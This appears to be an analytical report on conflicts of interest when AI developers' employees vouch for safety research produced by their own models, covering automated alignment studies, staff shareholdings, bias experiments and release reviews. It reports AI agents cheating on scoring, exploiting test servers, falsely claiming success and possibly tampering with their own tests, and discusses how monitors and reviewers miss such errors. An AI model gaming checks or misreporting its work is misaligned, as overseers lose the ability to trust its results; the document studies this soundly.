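# Conflicts of interest when AI developers' staff vouch for safety research produced by their own AI

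## AI-produced safety research and what its human endorser claims

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to act on the aims its developers intend. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use those models to do part of this research. An AI system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and writes up the outcome. People outside the company then have to decide whether to believe the result, often with little to go on except an endorsement, which is a person's statement that the work is sound enough to rely on. That person may be a staff endorser, who works for the developer whose AI produced the research, or an outside endorser.

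The staff endorser has a conflict of interest. In medicine, where the concept has been worked out with some care, the term does not imply dishonesty, although it sounds like an accusation in ordinary speech.

### What a conflict of interest is

Dennis Thompson of Harvard University gave the standard definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He defined it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and the secondary interest is typically money. In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine restated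 the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. The committee also counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or students as secondary interests.

The primary interest of someone who endorses safety research is to tell readers accurately whether the research is sound. The secondary interests are whatever the endorser could gain by saying that it is, such as pay or standing at the company.

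The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest changes anything. The committee described a finding of conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person in it, and regarded most secondary interests, including money, as legitimate within limits. Rules on conflicts therefore do not depend on motives. Outsiders cannot reliably establish motives, and trying to would be intrusive. Decision-makers are not always fully aware of their own motives either, as Thompson (2009) points out in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*. Thompson also rejects the argument that professionals should be judged by their results and not their finances, because many of the people a decision affects cannot judge whether it is valid, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

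Conflicts also vary in severity. According to Thompson, a conflict is more severe when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the professional has more discretion. A laboratory technician who follows a fixed protocol has less discretion, and so fewer ways to go wrong, than the scientist who runs the trial. A conflict is less severe when people who have no conflict themselves can review the decision.

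Sources differ on what counts as a conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, would limit the term to interests that a person could in principle give up and that push judgement in a predictable direction. A shareholding in the developer meets both conditions, but a sincere belief that automated research will work does not. The Institute of Medicine's committee counts career ambition, while Bero and Grundy exclude it because a scientist can win fame on either side of a question. That reasoning suits a university better than a company, where an employee who vouches for the firm's research may not have the same prospects as one who casts doubt on it.

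### Two studies in which AI systems did the research

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplied the clearest examples of AI-produced safety research in 2026. The April study took up weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the day when people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. A stronger model learns from those labels. The problem is to find a training method that lets the student outgrow its teacher's mistakes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

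PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's score, s is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, and c is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a task in which the model picks the better of two chat replies. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum and a server that returned scores. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

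*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account, reports that the top method scored 0.94 on a new mathematics task and 0.47 on a new coding task, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding results worse. Anthropic's staff also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using the company's own training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and they did not try richer ways of scoring it.

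In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the exercise to ten known faults of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods and try them on a small open model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. The experimenters scored each method on three to five public benchmarks. They computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. They discarded any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

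The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, where a model exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not iterate on their proposals, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

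Some agents cheated by trying to get round the rules to raise the score. An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those attempts.

The last experiment used one of Anthropic's own models instead of small open ones. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. On Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations and grades its conduct, the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full production training, closed 72%.

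### What outsiders can rerun

Both teams published their code, and most of the headline numbers come from models anyone can download, but the rest of the evidence is harder to access.

| Finding | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| April: PGR of 0.97 on chat, 0.94 on mathematics, 0.47 on coding | Retrain the open models with the public code and data |
| April: no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing; the training system and the comparison data belong to Anthropic |
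| August: improvements on ten faults in small open models | Retrain and rescore, at about half an hour of computing per method |
| August: cheating in 2.4% of attempts | Run new searches and count again, which would not audit the original count |
| August: 65% against 72% on Claude Opus 4.8 | Audit the released model with Petri, but not the early checkpoint |

Rerunning the methods requires only open models, but rerunning the search that found them requires Claude, on whatever terms Anthropic sells access to it. A second search may well find something else.

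Readers have to take the company's word for the findings that bear most directly on products in use. In one small case, Anthropic's plain-language account of the April study calls the method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, while the technical report by Wen and colleagues calls it one of the top performers and gives its PGR as 0.78. Another method in the same report reached 0.93. Only people at Anthropic can resolve this discrepancy, which matters because a failure by the best method would count for more against the whole approach than a failure by a middling one.

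In a similar case in August, Chen and colleagues compared their winning set of about 2,400 training examples with published recipes that use roughly 300,000 and over 1.4 million, figures any reader can look up. Anthropic went further in its own summary, calling the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. An outsider would need to know what the production procedure consists of to check that ratio.

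Publishing the disappointing Sonnet 4 result counts in the company's favour, because the result weakened the headline claim and nobody outside the company could have found it.

### Four claims in one endorsement

An endorser who calls a piece of research "sound" may mean one or more of four things, which require different evidence. A reader cannot tell from that word alone how many of them the endorser means.

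The most modest claim an endorser can make is that the experiment ran as the write-up describes. Checking this requires the code and the logs, so it is a natural job for staff. In the August study, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before any results came in, and an AI monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. Chen and colleagues adopted this arrangement because the agents produce far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. A person who vouches for all 1,601 attempts is therefore vouching mainly for the monitoring. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so it may miss the same problems that the research agents tend to miss.

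The next claim is that the result is correct, meaning that the method produced the improvement, not luck or a leak. For open models, a rerun by anyone can largely settle this. The check is worthwhile because the top score among 150 noisy measurements is too high on average, as Chen and colleagues note of their own figures. In April, the agents could also submit answers to the scoring server without limit, which Wen and colleagues say made the test set more like practice material. Those agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, for example, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them.

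A result can be correct and still not carry over to other models and settings. In the August study, three teams of agents worked on resistance to disguised harmful requests, each against a single benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark. When the experimenters scored each team's winner on three related benchmarks that it had not trained for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues recommend using several benchmarks at once, as they did for their main results, which did transfer. But only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can test whether results transfer to its closed models. No one tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

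The largest claim an endorser can make is that the research is good enough to base a decision on, such as whether to release a model. No experiment can establish this, so the endorser has to judge how closely the benchmarks resemble the dangers that matter, which faults have no benchmark yet, and how much remaining doubt is tolerable. Logs and reruns can inform that judgement but can't settle it. Developers already rely on this kind of staff judgement when they decide on releases.

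By Thompson's measure, the same conflict of interest is more severe when a staff member judges whether the findings justify a release than when they confirm that the code matches the write-up. Checking the code involves little discretion and others can repeat it, whereas the judgment about release involves a great deal of discretion and few outsiders are in a position to contradict it.

### Why careful reading may not be enough

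In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute give reasons to doubt that sceptical readers can do without endorsers by studying the research closely. Their argument does not require the AI to sabotage anything.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear criteria for success, such as mathematical proofs, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack them. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, so people tend to approve the same kinds of wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard-to-supervise and find them throughout alignment research, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Researchers instead rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then have to judge what the results imply.

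Developers train models partly on human approval. Training pushes the model away from errors that reviewers spot, but an error they miss gets the same approval as a correct answer and stays. The remaining errors are therefore disproportionately ones that reviewers do not see.

Suppose, for example, that a body of research contains 100 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 100 of the 200. If training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 of the easy-to-catch errors and 90 of the hard-to-catch ones remain, and the same reviewers find 18 of those 100. The research has improved because it contains half as many errors. But reviewers who once caught half of the errors now catch fewer than one in five, so a clean review is much weaker evidence than it used to be.

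Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI's mistakes may not look like human ones. They imagine an agent that gives the file for a deception test a name revealing its purpose, which lets the model being tested recognize the test. Reviewers would be unlikely to check for this mistake because a human researcher would hardly ever make it. The volume of output also pressures reviewers to hurry, and future solutions may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

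Papers that are each sound can together lead to an unsound conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as probable if a new model is safe as if it is not. If the papers are independent, together they favour safety by about 1,000 to 1 (2 to the tenth power). If all ten rest on one shared assumption about how such models behave, the combined figure may be barely better than 2 to 1. Papers produced by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions because the copies have the same training and habits, and some of these assumptions will have gone unnoticed.

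This argument is mostly about where automated research is heading, though Bowkis and colleagues also cite present-day failures. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Wen and colleagues report that they could understand their agents' ideas and verify them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them, though they expect harder cases to come.

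Chen and colleagues answer the argument by pointing out that their study uses an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human's judgement, to determine whether a fix works. This is a fair defence of the claim that the methods improve the scores. It is a weaker defence of the larger claims, because people chose the benchmarks, and whether a higher score means a safer model is the kind of question Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to get wrong. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

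A reader who wants to judge the research without an endorser therefore needs the logs of the original runs, access to the closed models, and enough expertise to recognise an unfamiliar kind of mistake, all before the decision is due. Some outsiders have the expertise, but the developer holds the logs and the models, so the people best placed to vouch for the research are mostly the developer's own employees.

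## What staff gain or lose by endorsing their company's research

An employee who vouches for the company's research may have pay, promotion, standing with colleagues and later jobs at stake. The financial stake is the easiest to measure, because Anthropic had to disclose its staff's stock options before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Finding out how often any of these stakes changes an endorsement is much harder. No one appears to have compared endorsers who had a lot to gain with those who had little, so the evidence comes from testimony and from experiments in accounting and law.

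### Salary and shares

Salary alone gives staff little reason to endorse their company's research, because it does not depend on whether a given study holds up. Anthropic's base pay for staff software engineers runs from $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. An employee who refused to endorse a study would risk that income only if they lost their job over it.

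Shares give staff a stronger incentive, because their value depends on how well the company does. Start-ups often pay staff partly in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed "exercise price", usually the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. Options vest in stages, so employees must stay for a set time to earn the right to use them. The gain on each option is the market price minus the exercise price. Anthropic's 2024 options had an average exercise price of $1.30, so at the $83 a share that investors paid in the public offering, the average gain was $81.70 per option.

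Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on September 30, 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report. About $73 billion of that had vested. The other $46 billion would go only to people who stayed until it vested, and averages roughly $8.7 million for each of 5,300 employees. The actual distribution is very uneven, and Anthropic did not disclose it.

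Outside estimates of staff holdings therefore differ. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reported that Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million in equity. The research firm Sacra counted only vested equity and put the number at about 2,800 people, some of whom had already left. Early hires did best. In *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, Weinberg reported a New York Times calculation that $1 million of options awarded in 2024 had become about $66 million of stock on average.

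Before the listing, staff had few chances to sell. In a 2025 buyback, people with at least two years at Anthropic could each sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The listing's terms let employees other than the founders sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, most need a 10b5-1 plan, a written commitment to sell a set number of shares at a set price and date. Many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

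The listing lets staff reduce their financial stake by selling shares and putting the money elsewhere. But most of them still hold most of their shares, and they can watch the price move every trading day. On the first day, the price fell from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close, so someone with 100,000 shares lost $1.4 million on paper. The sales plans make it harder for employees to sell on inside news, but an employee with a sale scheduled for March still wants the price to be high then.

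A single endorsement rarely moves a share price. If a favourable safety study raised Anthropic's value by 0.1%, an employee with $10 million in shares would gain $10,000. A study that allowed a major release to go ahead could be worth far more. For most endorsers, though, unvested equity is probably the larger financial pressure. For someone with $5 million unvested, a rise of two percentage points in the chance of losing the job means an expected loss of $100,000. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. Staff may also stay because they like the work.

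Employees who plan to donate their shares still have an interest in the share price. Anthropic matches shares that staff pledge to charity, at three to one for people it hired before May 17, 2024 and one to one for later hires. An early employee who pledges $1 million in shares directs $4 million to charity. A 10% fall in the share price would cut that by $400,000, which may matter a good deal even to someone who doesn't want the money for themselves.

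Anthropic's management has noticed this conflict of interest. Its recruiters reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, though a candidate who wants the job can guess which answer the recruiter wants to hear.

The total size of these holdings is well documented, but their effect on endorsements is not. Anthropic is an extreme case. One safety study matters less to the share price of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, because Alphabet has large businesses in search and advertising.

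### Promotion and credit

An endorser who worked on the project also gains reputation by endorsing it. A sound result can support a publication and a promotion, while a doubtful one may leave the endorser with little to show for months of work. This incentive is stronger when an AI system did most of the work, because the human can then claim credit mainly for setting up the project and recognising that the output was good. An endorser who decides that the output was not good gives up much of that credit.

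In September 2026, Reuters reported testimony from current and former staff of AI developers, including the claim that the companies give more praise to people who build than to people who urge caution (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). If that is right, staff gain more by endorsing their company's research than by declining to, even when no manager asks them to do either.

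The claim is an impression, and dissatisfied people may be the most willing to talk to reporters. Promotion records would be a better test, because they could show whether reviewers who held up projects advanced as fast as those who approved them, but developers do not publish them. Research papers offer some indirect support. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study by Birhane and colleagues of 100 prominent machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethical principles. But that study examined papers, not promotions, and it predates most of today's safety teams.

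Safety teams give credit for finding faults, and a researcher can build a career on exposing bad behaviour in models. But a reviewer will probably get less credit for finding a fault in a colleague's safety method a week before the company announces the method.

### Colleagues and later employers

Staff endorsers usually know the authors and will need their help on other projects. Refusing to endorse a paper may strain those relationships, delay a friend's publication, or embarrass a manager who has already praised the work. Nobody has measured this incentive inside AI companies, but it has the best experimental support of the four. Several experiments described below found that taking someone's side biases judgement even when no money depends on it.

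The argument about later jobs is more speculative. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher with a reputation for obstruction has few other places to find similar work, computing power and pay. Universities are a partial alternative, but Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

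Developers compete fiercely for researchers, so a critic of one company may be hired by another. Some dissenters have made careers outside the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he lost confidence in it and partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He now runs a research nonprofit. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). These two cases are weak evidence of how dissenters usually fare, because reporters are less likely to quote people who left and found nothing comparable.

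Staff who dissent can also lose influence. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. A co-author told TIME that many of the staff who confided worries expected to lose their ability to affect key decisions if they went public. Refusing to endorse a paper is much milder than going public, but a researcher who wants a say in next month's release may let a weak paper pass for the same reason.

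### How a stake biases an honest judgement

An endorser can give in to any of these pressures without lying. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call it "moral seduction" when professionals fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. One psychological explanation is that self-interest acts quickly and automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. A reviewer who hopes a result is true looks harder for flaws in the evidence against it than in the evidence for it, but still feels that the conclusion came from the evidence alone.

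Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first tested this on 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half that they were working for a potential outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

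The gap is modest, but the auditors in the experiment had almost no reason to be partial, since they had no real client and no money depended on their answers. They also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

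Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, tested whether people could set a partisan role aside when they were paid to be accurate. The volunteers worked in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and the other two played their agents, who each reviewed their client's valuation and advised on the price. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. The agents knew the estimate should be impartial and they would earn an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million.

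In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Paying the agents for accuracy did not remove the bias. They suspected that their role had influenced them, but on average they estimated the effect at less than $1 million.

Moore and colleagues also varied whether agents received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or a reward at the client's discretion. The form of payment did not significantly affect the agents' private estimates. In the other experiment, every agent received the same flat fee, and sellers' agents still gave much higher estimates than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Spending a few minutes getting to know the client did not significantly increase the bias. The agents were also overconfident, as 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of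 the experts', but only 25% of all the agents' estimates were.

These results suggest that a staff endorser who sold every share would still not be neutral. They do not show that large shareholdings are harmless, because the payments came to a few dollars and each payment group had only about 19 agents, too few to detect a small effect. They also do not show what a serious reward for accuracy would do, since the bonus was only $3.

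Criticism doesn't prove that a reviewer is independent. Only 17% of agents who hoped for a reward from the client endorsed the client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the other agents. But two-thirds of the changes proposed by those hoping for a reward moved the price further in the client's favour.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews work that helps to explain when the bias enters. Volunteers read the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver. The experimenters randomly assigned each person to be plaintiff or defendant and asked them to predict what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $14,500 higher than defendants', and plaintiffs also thought a higher settlement was fair. As with the agents, a large gap remained despite the bonus.

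In a second version, only 6% of the pairs who learned their roles after reading the file failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. Much of the bias therefore arose while people read the evidence. Staff who endorse their company's research always know whose it is before they read it.

Babcock and Loewenstein report that warning people about the bias did little. Having them list the weaknesses of their own case helped more, cutting failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. An AI developer could similarly have staff write down the best reasons to doubt a result before they endorse it. This might reduce the bias, but nobody has tested it on reviewers of AI research, and the setting differs from a lawsuit because everyone in the company hopes for the same answer and no one faces an opponent.

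### Motives that favour an honest no

Many safety researchers joined AI companies because they feared what the technology could do. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. To someone with that fear, a false endorsement could be a moral disaster. If it added a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, that would amount to 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone who gives much weight to strangers' lives should turn down a promotion to prevent them.

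This motive is strong when the endorser suspects an error, but it does less to prevent the endorsement of errors they haven't noticed. It can also favour endorsement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that a developer can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. An employee who shares that aim, and thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in front, has a further reason to hope that its safety methods work. Outsiders also can't assume that every endorser has this background. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, and Weinberg reports that it has sought more people with ordinary technology and business careers.

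Reputation deters false endorsements when exposure is likely. Let G be what the endorser gains from a yes, L the loss if someone exposes the endorsement as wrong, and p the probability of exposure while the endorser still has something to lose. A purely self-interested endorser should refuse to vouch for work known to be bad when

p × L > G

If endorsing an unsound claim gains an employee $50,000 and exposure would cost them $500,000, they come out ahead on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. The chance could be well above that for a false benchmark score on an open model, since outsiders can retrain the model and check. It could be far below 10% for a judgement that good scores make a new model safe enough to release, since even the absence of visible harm is little evidence of whether the judgement was careful.

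Delay weakens the deterrent further. If an error takes five years to surface, the endorser may have changed jobs and sold their shares in the company. Blame may also be hard to assign when an AI system did the work, several colleagues approved it and other experts would have made the same mistake.

Restrictions on selling shares can give staff a reason to prevent failures that would become public within months, because such a failure could lower the share price while they still hold most of their equity. They have no such reason to prevent failures that come after they have sold.

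The risk of a catastrophe does little to deter an endorser who is thinking only of personal gain, even though a catastrophe would harm them too. One endorsement changes the probability of catastrophe very little, while its rewards come soon and are fairly certain. If an endorsement raised that probability by one in a million, even an endorser who valued their own life at $100 million would count the added danger as a cost of only $100. That is too little to outweigh the personal gain, though concern for the other people at risk can outweigh it.

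The opposing motives may therefore be enough to keep endorsements accurate when outsiders can soon check the claims. They are much less reliable when errors surface late or never, as is common in tasks that are hard to supervise.

### Staff who speak against their employers' interest

The September 2026 testimony is also evidence that employees don't simply say whatever helps their company. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10% for the next decade, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). He said this about two months before Anthropic's listing, when a great deal of his colleagues' money depended on investors' confidence.

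These warnings are about AI in general, though, and an endorser has to judge a particular piece of research. It is easier to say that the technology is dangerous than that a colleague's paper is wrong. At Anthropic the general warning is close to company policy, since the company told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Such a warning can even support the argument that a careful company should be the one to build advanced AI.

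When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Because he was leaving, his accusation is little evidence of what current employees feel able to say.

Anthropic's research papers are a closer comparison. Staff published both the disappointing Sonnet 4 result and the agents' cheating while employed there. This is good evidence that they were willing to report bad news, although in each case the bad news only qualified a success.

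## Release decisions that rest on staff judgement

Refusing to endorse safety research has greater consequences when a launch depends on the endorsement. At least eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies on the severe risks of their models, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Under policies like these, an employee's opinion of the evidence can help decide when a model goes on sale.

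### How a safety finding becomes a condition of release

Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for dangerous abilities. They describe each ability in advance, test new models for it, and commit to stronger safeguards for a model that may have it. In July 2025 OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The classification activated extra safeguards, including closer scrutiny of every prompt about biology.

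According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, specialist teams first test the model and write a report, which another internal team critiques. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which safeguards the model needs. Outside experts contribute tests and advice but do not make the decision.

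Anyone in this chain who finds the evidence too weak delays the launch while colleagues run more tests, build stronger safeguards or write a better argument. The same would be true if a developer cited a safety method invented by AI agents as a reason to think a new model safe. Someone would have to vouch for the method before the launch, and would delay the launch if they weren't yet ready to do so.

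Developers write these policies and can change them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the companies closely, calls flexibility the basic design principle of Anthropic's current policy. He expects a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a way around it. If he is right, a reviewer's refusal is less likely to stop a launch than the written policy implies.

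### Time pressure on safety tests

Some of the best evidence that deadlines affect safety testing comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with dangerous goals could in principle have tampered with the tests. Anthropic considered the risk insignificant because it had found no such goals in Opus 4.6 and thought the model's training unlikely to produce them. That argument is somewhat circular if the model also helped to maintain the tests for such goals. The company also warned that teams on short schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

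A second example is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described in a system card dated July 24, 2026. Mahajan, in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, objected that the company had skipped its slower tests of chemical and biological risk for lack of time. These include studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, which are slow because people have to do the work. Participants in one such trial of Opus 4.6 had three days. Mahajan thought the omission serious because Opus 5 had matched or beaten the company's Mythos 5 model on nearly every automated benchmark, but still agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about the risk. Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release.

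Anthropic also reviews new models before its own staff use them widely. Mowshowitz welcomes this in *Anthropic Risk Report* but notes that the early review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among key people, and relies largely on tests of older versions of the model. The company cites practical necessity. Mowshowitz replies that the main review could come before internal use, which may pose the greatest danger.

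None of these cases includes a reviewer who would have opposed release if given another week. Most of the cases come from one company, which may be because it discloses more than others, not because it rushes more. Transformer reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no safety information when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether xAI's staff had rushed the safety tests or skipped them.

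### The survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic rated one catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low", based mainly on the judgement of 16 employees. The risk was that AI might automate research and development, including research on AI itself, and speed it up dangerously. The employees judged the model's ability to do research, but nobody asked them whether any research it had already produced was sound.

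The case is still relevant to endorsements because Anthropic asked its own employees to settle a question that its tests no longer could, and one answer was more convenient for the company. But the employees were not vouching for their own projects, and they were making a forecast rather than checking a finished result.

Anthropic built "rule-out" tests to help assess whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. A model that does badly on such a test almost certainly can't do this, but one that does well may or may not be able to, so someone has to decide on other grounds. Opus 4.6 did well on most of the tests. It scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks where the cut-off was 0.60. With experimental software around it, the model also made a piece of code run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold gain that Anthropic equated with 40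 hours of expert work.

The company therefore asked 16 technical staff whether better tools and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model work through long tasks) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

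Staff then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, gave the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

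The system card was more tentative, placing the model in a "gray zone" and describing the case for ruling out the threshold as weaker than for any earlier model. The two documents addressed somewhat different questions, since the system card was about automating one junior job and the risk report was about automating whole fields of research. Even so, readers of the risk report alone would not have learned that almost a third of the respondents had first given a different answer.

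A "yes" from respondents would probably not have stopped the launch. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security it already had and a written argument that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. The company had earlier promised to write such an argument for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on judgements as subjective as this one. Respondents may therefore have felt less pressure than the survey's importance to the risk rating suggests.

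### What METR found

Most of what outsiders know about how Anthropic ran the survey comes from an outside review by METR, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, begun in March and published on May 8, 2026. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level at issue, and told respondents at the start that it was a main input on ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead respondents to understate what the model could do, but classed it as a minor issue.

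METR was more troubled by the choice of answers. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic could have published the same statement, that none of the respondents thought the model met the threshold, even if all of them had believed the chance was 40%, which is not very low.

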